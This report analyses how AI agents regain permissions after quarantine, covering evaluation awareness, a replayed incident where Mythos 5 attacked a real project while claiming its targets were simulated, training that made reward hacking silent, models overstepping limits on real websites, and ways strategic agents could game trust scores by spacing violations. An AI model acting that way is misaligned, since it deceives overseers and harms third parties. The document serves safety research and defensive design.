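The simplest way to find out whether a model has noticed a test is to read its reasoning. The institute's figures for two Claude models, which Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) cite in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, show how misleading this can be:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
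| Mentioned being evaluated without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

The newer model's reasoning suggested that it noticed tests about a fifth as often as the older model, but when asked directly, it identified them nearly four times as often. Asking is also flawed, because the question may itself suggest to the model that it is being tested. When asked, unmodified Kimi K2.6 called nearly every session in the organism experiments an evaluation, but it raised the possibility unprompted in at most a quarter of them.

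A third method is to examine the model's internal activity. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, trained a simple detector on the internal activity of six open-weight models. At its best layer in each model, the detector ranked a test prompt as more test-like than an ordinary one more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. However, at least 93.9% of the models' responses contained no sign that the model was aware of a test. The detector also did not predict which prompts would lead a model to mention a test. The test prompts and ordinary prompts came from different collections, so the detector may partly have picked up differences in style.

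To check whether such detectors work, researchers need to know when a model has recognised a test. Donnelly and colleagues therefore trained a model organism, based on Qwen3.5-27B, to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it thinks it is being evaluated, and not to mention evaluation in its reasoning. They tried three families of detection methods on its internal activity, including ten simple detectors like the one above. None consistently did better than chance at predicting when the sign would appear.

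Their model organism reacted mostly to exam questions. When the prompt identified it as one of the models that use the sign, it produced the sign in 99.7% of answers on a general knowledge test but in only 5% of answers to a set of harmful requests, so the experiment provides less evidence about recognising safety tests. The researchers still consider it an easy case because the cues were so conspicuous.

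A model can recognise a test without behaving differently. According to Donnelly and colleagues' survey of earlier work, adding or removing thoughts about evaluation changed how often some models acted covertly. In other experiments, on open-weight reasoning models, adding or removing such thoughts had at most a small effect on the answers. The effect therefore varies from model to model, and engineers would have to measure it for the one they are thinking of putting back in control.

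### Replaying a real incident

Most of these experiments use invented situations, but a real one arose by accident. In July 2026, UK AISI was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with open internet access when the model tried to get malicious code into a software project run by a real person unconnected to the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

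Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", so it may have mistakenly believed they weren't real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the incident without an internet connection. Just before the point where the model submitted the code, they added up to 16 pieces of information to the summary of earlier work it relied on, indicating that the target was a real, unrelated person. They then either let the model continue for up to 50 turns in a simulation or stopped and asked it about the target.

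After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of bounds and would harm a real person, but it attacked anyway. Even with all 16 additions, it attacked in every run the researchers observed. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the other six models in this comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked separately, that attacking would do harm. This result depended partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the target was a real person, just Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

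The experiment measured the difference between what models did and what they said when asked, which is not quite the same as the difference between unwatched and watched behaviour. It still matters for probation, because an engineer who interviews a model about its limits before returning its access might get excellent answers from a model that ignores those limits two hours into a hard task. The gap can be explained without assuming that the model plans to regain control. The researchers suggest that training may carry over better to direct questions than to long tasks, though they did not test this.

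Only Opus 5.5 didn't attack. In its reasoning, it more often raised the possibility that someone was testing its alignment, and the researchers think this may explain part of the improvement over earlier Claude models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that in Anthropic's own replays, Mythos 5 started the attack 83% of the time and three other models did so between 0% and 13% of the time. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they recognise evaluations.

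Thinking that a situation is artificial can make a model more or less restrained. Mythos 5 justified going ahead by claiming that its targets were simulated, often on weak evidence. For example, it took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the project's maintainer was an AI, though many human programmers keep such a file. Opus 5.5 seems to have shown restraint when it suspected an alignment test.

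### Penalising what a model admits

Engineers who find a model discussing misconduct in its reasoning may be tempted to train the model not to discuss it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any released model, that included this kind of training pressure. The misconduct was reward hacking, which means scoring well through a shortcut instead of doing the task.

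In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Google reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. A monitor that relied on the model's own admissions would then miss about four times as many. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the rise in silent shortcuts.

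This was one small run, and nothing suggests that the model intended to hide anything. Training made admissions less common, which affects a probation record in the same way as deliberate hiding would. Engineers who penalise a model's reasoning during a repair should expect fewer recorded violations even if the repair fails.

### What a clean probation record shows

Suppose engineers had put the sales organism on probation for 300 watched sessions after its reinforcement learning. It followed the rule in practically every watched session, so its record would probably have been clean or nearly clean. With no failures, the usual calculation would have put the failure rate below 1%. But the same model broke the rule in more than 90% of unwatched sessions. The estimate would have been correct for watched sessions, and engineers could rely on it as long as the monitoring continued and the model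 knew about it.

Leaving out any sign of monitoring would have helped expose one organism but not another. When the file was missing, the Kimi organism broke the rule about half the time, so it would have had roughly a 0.1% chance of completing ten such sessions without a violation. The Qwen3.8-27B organism complied in 99% to 100% of sessions without the file, so it would probably have passed. It broke the rule only when something indicated that nobody was watching. To expose it, engineers would have to stage sessions that appear unmonitored and record them.

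Staging such sessions convincingly is getting harder. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the results. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment for a similar reason.

Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model said it was in a simulation, because Mythos 5 made the same claim about a real person. By that standard, Mythos 5's attacks in the replays are a good reason to keep it off the open internet. Opus 5.5's good behaviour in its replays is a much weaker reason to let it back on, because a model that had recognised the test could have behaved the same way.

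## Restoring an AI agent's permissions after quarantine

Access to the open internet is one of many permissions an AI agent such as Mythos 5 can lose. An agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that read files, search databases, send emails or move money. The company running the agent can grant or withdraw each tool separately. After a violation, the company may quarantine the agent, cutting it off from some or all of its tools, data and networks until someone decides what to restore.

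Restoring an agent's permissions is more complicated than returning control in the rover, where the only choice is between two controllers. Whoever releases an agent has to choose which tools it gets back, in what order and on what evidence. Some designs base most of these decisions on a trust score that rises with good outcomes, falls with bad ones, and determines what the agent may do. Others restore permissions in fixed stages, with waiting periods and human approval.

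### Permission for a single call

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) combines a trust score with a check on every tool call. The agent has no standing authority. For each call, it states a purpose and requests a token, a signed permit for that use, from a policy engine. The policy engine is ordinary software that follows written rules, so the agent cannot persuade it to make an exception.

In the paper's banking example, the agent needs a trust score of at least 0.8 and a valid token for checking the account balance to send money. The payment token lasts only 30 seconds and covers one transfer. The engine also refuses the payment if the recipient's name appears only in untrusted text that the agent has read, such as a note attached to an incoming transfer.

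That last check protects against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that the agent will read. Suresh and Gao ran 949 such attacks from a standard benchmark. AgentCap reduced the share of successful attacks from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o, and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4.

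Like the Black-Box Simplex design, AgentCap grants authority one command at a time. It adds a trust score that reflects the agent's past actions.

### A score that cannot rise in quarantine

The score *t* lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.8. By default, it changes as follows:

- After a normal outcome, *t* becomes *t* + 0.01(1 − *t*), which closes 1% of the gap to full trust.
- After an anomaly, *t* becomes 0.7*t*.

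An anomaly is either a request that the engine rejects or a completed call that the surrounding system marks as abnormal. Three in a row lower the agent's score from 0.8 to 0.56, then 0.392, then 0.274. After the second, the agent loses its permission to change anything. Below 0.3, it loses all its tokens and AgentCap puts it in a sandbox, which here amounts to quarantine.

Suresh and Gao don't give the default threshold for losing write access, but it must lie between 0.392 and 0.56. If it is 0.5, one of the values they tested, the way back looks like this:

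| Anomalies in a row | Score | Normal outcomes to pass 0.5 | Normal outcomes to reach 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.560 | None | 79 |
| 2 | 0.392 | 20 | 111 |
| 3 | 0.274 | 38 | 129 |

The last row is hypothetical, because an agent in the sandbox can't produce normal outcomes. The engine refuses it every token, and each refusal counts as another anomaly. Ten requests would lower its score from 0.274 to 0.008. Suresh and Gao don't describe a way for an agent to leave the sandbox, so a person would have to release it and choose a new score. An agent released at 0.3 returns to the sandbox after one anomaly, while an agent released at 0.5 returns after two.

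The experiments with the score tested only how an agent enters quarantine. Across 23 settings, an agent was quarantined after between 1 and 10 anomalies, and a legitimate request included in each trial still went through. The experiments did not test how well the recovery rule separates agents that deserve release from those that don't.

The refusals behind a low score may also be poor evidence about the agent. An attacker could get an honest but gullible agent quarantined by planting three payment instructions in its documents. Three clumsy requests, such as asking to send money before checking the balance, could have the same result. AgentCap logs the exact reason for each refusal, so the person deciding on release can look for the cause instead of relying on the score.

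The rule is lenient toward an agent that misbehaves on purpose. One anomaly lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and 79 normal outcomes restore it. An agent could therefore misuse a payment once in every 80 calls indefinitely without coming near quarantine.

### Counting clean operations

*SAFEFLOW* (Li, Zou et al., 2025) bases permissions on levels instead of a continuous score. Every agent and every piece of information has a level, and level 0 is for the most trusted agents and the most sensitive information. An agent cannot see information more sensitive than its own level. If it mishandles something at level 1, it immediately drops to level 2 and can no longer see anything at level 1.

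To move back up, it needs a good record over its last 100 operations. The system treats each operation as a success or a violation and estimates the probability that the next one will be a success. It starts from a uniform prior, meaning that every probability is equally likely at first. If all operations count equally, then after *s* successes and *v* violations the estimate is

*P* = (1 + *s*) / (2 + *s* + *v*)

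Promotion by one level requires *P* to exceed a threshold, for which Li and colleagues suggest 0.98. A new agent with no violations exceeds it after 49 operations. An agent with one violation needs 98 clean operations, since 99/101 is just over 0.98. With two violations it would need 147, but only the last 100 operations count, so it has to wait until one of the violations is no longer among them.

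Those 98 clean operations can come before the violation. If an agent completes 99 clean operations and then leaks a document, its last 100 operations contain 99 successes, so *P* is 100/102, or 98.04%. The agent drops a level for the leak and meets the numerical test for promotion at the same time. An agent that commits one violation in every 100 operations always meets that test.

A verifier, an AI model with a higher trust level than the agent, makes the final decision and might refuse. For the count to mean anything after a violation, it should restart from zero. Gatta and colleagues' simulations suggested the same for agents that return under a new name.

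A threshold of 0.98 is also low for an agent that works quickly, because it allows an expected violation rate of almost 2%. At that rate, an agent that carried out 1,000 operations a day would commit nearly 20 violations daily.

Li and colleagues refine the count by giving more weight to operations on sensitive information. An operation at level *L* counts as *ce*<sup>−*kL*</sup> instead of 1, where the designer chooses *c* and *k*. This makes sense because careful handling of public web pages is weak evidence of how an agent would handle medical records. But a demoted agent can no longer access the sensitive information, so it can only produce the evidence that counts least.

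With some weights, an agent can never regain its permissions. Even without any violations, *P* exceeds 0.98 only if the operations in the record have a total weight above 48. If *c* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, an operation at level 2 has a weight of 0.37, and 100 of them add up to only 37. An agent at level 2 would therefore stay there however well it behaved. Setting *c* to 2 would solve the problem. Before turning on such a system, a designer should check that an agent can regain its permissions under the chosen weights.

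### What the counts cost a patient agent

As with other forms of probation, a strategic agent can do its job until the count is complete. The table shows how much it loses by waiting if it makes one call every ten seconds and discounts a future gain by a factor *δ* per call.

| Requirement | Time | Value lost by waiting, *δ* = 0.99 | Value lost by waiting, *δ* = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 normal outcomes (AgentCap, from 0.274 to above 0.5) | 6 minutes | 32% | 4% |
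| 98 clean operations (SAFEFLOW, after one violation) | 16 minutes | 63% | 9% |
| 129 normal outcomes (AgentCap, from 0.274 to 0.8) | 22 minutes | 73% | 12% |

The AgentCap rows assume that someone has released the agent without changing its score. All three step counts are far below the 458 steps that an agent with *δ* = 0.99 would wait for a hundredfold gain. The patient agent with *δ* = 0.999 loses almost nothing by waiting, and 22 minutes of office work would not obviously deter a software agent.

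Longer counts would help a little, but honest agents would have to complete them too. AgentCap's narrow tokens help more because they limit what a trusted agent can take. Even at a score of 1, the agent can make only one payment per token, to a recipient supported by trusted information, so a long wait gains it only one payment to someone the user probably meant to pay anyway.

The protection depends on what the tokens restrict. Some attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o changed details that the rules did not cover. Others aimed only to make the agent write something false, which requires no tool.

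### Waiting periods measured in days

A waiting period measured in calendar time, rather than in 98 fast operations, gives people a chance to investigate. Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), who work at Ericsson, propose such a scheme for mobile phone networks in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*. The paper covers the software tools that AI agents use to adjust a network, including tools from other companies. Its example is a tool that recommends how far to tilt an antenna and starts giving bad advice after a faulty update.

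Each tool has a score from 0 to 100 and is in one of several states:

| State | What the tool may do | What it needs to move up |
|---|---|---|
| Revoked | Nothing | An operator's approval and a remedy for the root cause |
| Restricted | Read, but not change anything | An operator's approval and a score of at least 70 |
| Monitored | Everything, under closer observation | 14 days without an anomaly and a score of at least 80 |
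| Trusted | Everything | – |

Unlike AgentCap, this scheme gives a tool a way out of the lowest state. The tool can do nothing in that state to earn its release, so an operator has to move it to the restricted state. There, the tool can show how it behaves, but it cannot change the network. The paper is inconsistent about whether an operator must also approve the final step to full trust.

The minimum observation period before a revoked tool can regain full trust grows with repeated failures, from 7 days the first time to 14, then 28, and at most 56. This resembles doubling the wait after each Simplex override, but with a cap, so the tool always has some chance of returning.

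The 14 clean days are weaker evidence than they appear because the rule doesn't require a minimum amount of work. Most penalties fade with time or when the tool's output improves, so a tool that nobody used for two weeks could qualify as easily as one that gave 10,000 good recommendations. A designer could fix this by requiring a minimum number of both days and operations.

Removing trust is also slow. A trusted tool can drop only one state at a time, however far its score falls. It spends at least 24 hours in the monitored state, where it can still change the network, and at least four more in the restricted state before revocation. Sharma and colleagues want to avoid overreacting to a brief disturbance, which is reasonable for an antenna tool that has drifted a little. But an intruder who took over a trusted tool would keep write access for at least a day after the first alarm. A Simplex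 decision module, by contrast, takes control away immediately and can delay returning it.

The scheme offers a good way to limit the damage after a tool loses trust. The system lists every change the tool made in the past 72 hours and traces which services depend on them. In the antenna example, it finds 847 changes affecting three services. Operators can then reverse the harmful changes instead of resetting the whole network. Sharma and colleagues have evaluated the scheme only in simulation.

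### Human approval for each increase in autonomy

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *Making Agents More Consistent*, apply a simple asymmetry: a person must approve every increase in autonomy, but nobody needs to approve a decrease. Their company, Pheo, wants agents to turn repeated tasks into fixed scripts, which are cheaper than reasoning through the task each time. A script has to pass several checks before it takes over any work:

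1. The system confirms that the older method, to which it would return if the script failed, still runs.
2. It checks that the script keeps all the restrictions that applied to the older method.
3. It compares the script's sequence of actions with the older method's.
4. The script runs in shadow mode, then handles some real tasks, and finally a person decides whether to promote it.

The opening check would be just as useful before returning control to the rover's complex controller. The decision module needs to detect any brake failure since the last override before it relies on the brakes again.

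Reviewers can approve requests without looking at them. Weber and Taneja therefore propose monitoring the reviewers too, by recording how long they take, how often they reject requests and whether they open the evidence. If a reviewer approves requests within seconds and hasn't rejected one in three months, the system no longer admits new scripts for that kind of task without supervision. They have not tested this part of the design.

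One test shows how a log could mislead a reviewer. A system received 80 questions designed to be confusing and answered 50, 13 of them incorrectly. The comparison of actions would have missed 11 of those 13 errors because it records which tools a script calls, but not the values the script passes to them. A request for the wrong product's sales therefore looks the same as a request for the right product's sales. Similarly, a log that recorded only "sent a payment" would not help a reviewer decide whether to let an agent send another.

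### How AI models regain trust in one another

If AI models take over some of these decisions, as SAFEFLOW's verifier does, it matters how they react to an agent that has failed. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measured this in six models using a survival game. Four players need a four-part password to escape, and each knows one part. A player can pay a coin to check someone else's part or can announce the whole password. A player who announces a wrong password dies, and if nobody announces a password, a random player dies.

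Copies of the model under test controlled three players, and a script controlled the fourth, so Chen could decide when that player gave a wrong answer. She interpreted fewer checks as a sign of trust. For comparison, she ran each model without any memory of earlier games.

| Model | Checks per game, no memory | Teammate always right | Teammate wrong in the first game only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
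| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

The last column covers the ten games after the failure, in which the teammate was always right. Chen concludes that trust returns more slowly than it forms. A teammate with a clean record earned the capable models' trust within a few games, but after a failure in the first game, most models were still checking more by the eleventh than they would have without the failure. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept checking about as often as it would check a stranger. Sonnet is an exception, since its average was the same with and without the failure.

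The timing of failures also mattered. Chen compared two consecutive failures, in games 1 and 2, with two spread out, in games 1 and 5. Opus directed 53% of its checks at the teammate that had failed after the consecutive failures, compared with 37% after the spread ones. For Sonnet, the figures were 57% and 24%. The total number of checks was almost the same for both patterns, at about 2.2 per game for Opus and 2.1 for Sonnet. Consecutive failures therefore damaged that teammate's reputation more, without making either model more careful overall.

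Opus ended up less suspicious of its teammate when the teammate's failures came in games 4 and 5, after a good record, than when they came in games 1 and 2. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended up more suspicious when the failures came later.

These results come from five or ten runs per condition in a game with simple arithmetic puzzles, and they concern teammates, not operators restoring permissions. The results still suggest that two AI reviewers given the same record could reach different decisions about release from quarantine.

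AgentCap's score has the same bias against clusters. Three anomalies in a row lower the score to 0.274, which means quarantine. If 38 normal outcomes separate each anomaly from the next, the score ends at 0.456. Yet a cluster often has a single cause, such as a bad update, that engineers can find and fix. Anomalies spread over months suggest that the fault is still there, or that the agent is spacing its violations to stay above the threshold. A rule meant for strategic agents should therefore keep a lifetime count of serious violations as well as a score that recovers.

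Chen also found that constant suspicion hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash checked its teammates more than five times a game even when they had always been right, and it had the worst results in every condition. Almost all its deaths happened because nobody announced a password. Refusing to trust anyone could lose the game, much as leaving a car under its safety controller can keep it from reaching its destination.

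### Anthropic's suspensions and their terms

Anthropic suspended several kinds of activity in 2026 and published conditions for resuming them. Anthropic reports that on 23 July it began reviewing transcripts of its hacking evaluations, found that Claude might have reached the open internet, and stopped all such evaluations the same day. It later confirmed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, and an outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake.

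Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, sets out what had to change:

| What Anthropic suspended | Main conditions for resuming | Position on 31 August |
|---|---|---|
| Its own hacking evaluations | Software that blocks escape attempts as they happen, a review of earlier transcripts, stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running again |
| Partners' hacking evaluations | No internet by default, a supervised escape attempt beforehand, explicit limits in the prompt, live monitoring | Running again |
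| Higher-risk training environments | Similar blocking software, and in some cases a manual review | Mostly running again |

Almost all these conditions concern the model's surroundings rather than the model. Anthropic resumed the evaluations while it was still investigating why its models had behaved as they did. Its preliminary view was that they had reasoned their way to the false conclusion that real systems were simulated, and that they were too willing to do harm to finish a task. Neither problem had to be solved before testing resumed. This is close to the reasoning behind Simplex, and it makes sense for evaluations because studying a model's hacking skills usually requires letting it hack something.

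Under the conditions for partners, the partner tests the sandbox before an evaluation by asking the model to try to escape from it, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. An escape reveals a weakness that the partner can repair, but a failed attempt is weaker evidence about the sandbox's security, because a strategic model could hide a weakness it found to use later.

Anthropic had already used stricter conditions in the spring, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them, including tasks that rewarded cheating, and put each of these back only after someone had fixed it and it had passed a new review. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed a correct warning as a false alarm, which let flawed environments stay in training longer. Weber and Taneja's monitoring of reviewers is meant to catch this kind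 of failure.

In one case, Anthropic could undo the damage completely. In February it noticed that a model in training had begun to flatter an imaginary reviewer and game a reward for honesty. It discarded three days of training, went back to a saved copy from before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments that had produced the behaviour. Going back to a saved copy, like restarting a rover from a clean one, works only if engineers know when the problem began.

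The company applied the same idea to its staff when it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet exit criteria before going back. Setting such criteria in advance makes it harder to declare the work finished just because everyone wants it to be.

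### The halt to live internet access

In October, after widening its review beyond hacking tests, Anthropic reported that Claude models had taken actions on real websites that nobody had asked for. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, in most cases Claude couldn't finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. One model ran commands on a university's server after the analysis tool it was using produced an error. Another submitted a real government form when the practice copy failed to load.

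Anthropic then cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that restoring access depends on Anthropic establishing that its safeguards and monitoring are reliable. The reported condition has no date or pass mark, which leaves room for judgement but makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a later return is justified.

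Anthropic tested its new blocking tools on the cases it had found, and they stopped all of them. Passing this test is necessary, but it is weak evidence that the tools are adequate, just as it would be if a model were retrained on its own failures and then given the same test again. The tools also need to stop actions that nobody has thought of yet, which is harder when the model specialises in getting around obstacles.

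The case also shows why a clean record depends on how quickly anyone finds violations. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later. Under the Ericsson rule, an agent could have completed its 14 clean days five times while that violation went unnoticed in a transcript. A waiting period should be longer than it usually takes to detect a violation, or monitoring has to become faster.

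Nobody outside Anthropic had to approve the resumption of its evaluations. The company planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, but did not wait for the result. OpenAI likewise restored limited access to its long-horizon model after designing its own new tests. Axios notes that both companies were slowing or pausing some training and releases, but neither was stopping. A company that keeps training and releasing models has a commercial reason to find its own safeguards satisfactory, so an outside check would be more useful when access is restored than months later.

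### Comparison with Simplex

| | Simplex | Trust scores | Stages with human approval | Anthropic's suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is measured | The plant's state and the next command | Recent outcomes | Outcomes, elapsed time and repairs | Whether the new safeguards are in place |
| What bounds the harm | The recoverable region | Limits on each permission | Read-only access at first | Isolation, blocking and monitoring |
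| Whether motive matters | Not for the dangers the module checks | Yes, since an agent can earn trust in order to abuse it | Yes, unless the reviewer can detect it | Yes, if the model can find a gap in the barrier |
| Whether harm can be undone | The module acts before it happens | Only for some actions | Often, for changes to settings | Training, yes; actions on outside systems, often not |
| Who decides | A verified program | A program or an AI model | An operator | The company |

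The rows on motive and on harm depend on each other. Under Simplex, returning control too early usually causes only some delay and wear, whatever the controller's motive. If an AI agent emails a customer database to a stranger, the harm can't be undone, so the agent's motive matters. Restoring its email access too early can do far more harm than restoring it too late.

This difference applies to particular actions, not to agents as a whole. Suppose a company wants to put a quarantined coding agent back to work. If the agent edits files in a separate copy of a project, and the company keeps every earlier version on a system the agent can't reach, a bad edit is easy to reverse. The company could then follow Simplex closely by returning this permission soon, checking each change and withdrawing the permission again after a failure. Publishing the software or emailing customers is hard to reverse,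 so a check before each call, like the one in AgentCap, is a better substitute for the decision module than any score.

The check is still weaker than the rover's. Phan and colleagues could calculate whether a command would leave the rover enough room to brake. AgentCap's engine can confirm that a payment goes to a recipient the user mentioned, but not that the user owes the money. Researchers working on AI control protocols study how to get useful work from models that may be trying to subvert such checks.

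Trust scores also differ from Simplex in relying on the agent's past conduct. The rover's return condition depends on where the rover is now, so a controller that has issued a thousand good commands gets no extra freedom to drive at a wall. A trust score lets an agent gain permission for dangerous tasks by behaving well on easy ones. If a company uses a score at all, it would be safer to remove permissions when the score is low and to base permission for irreversible actions on something the agent can't accumulate.
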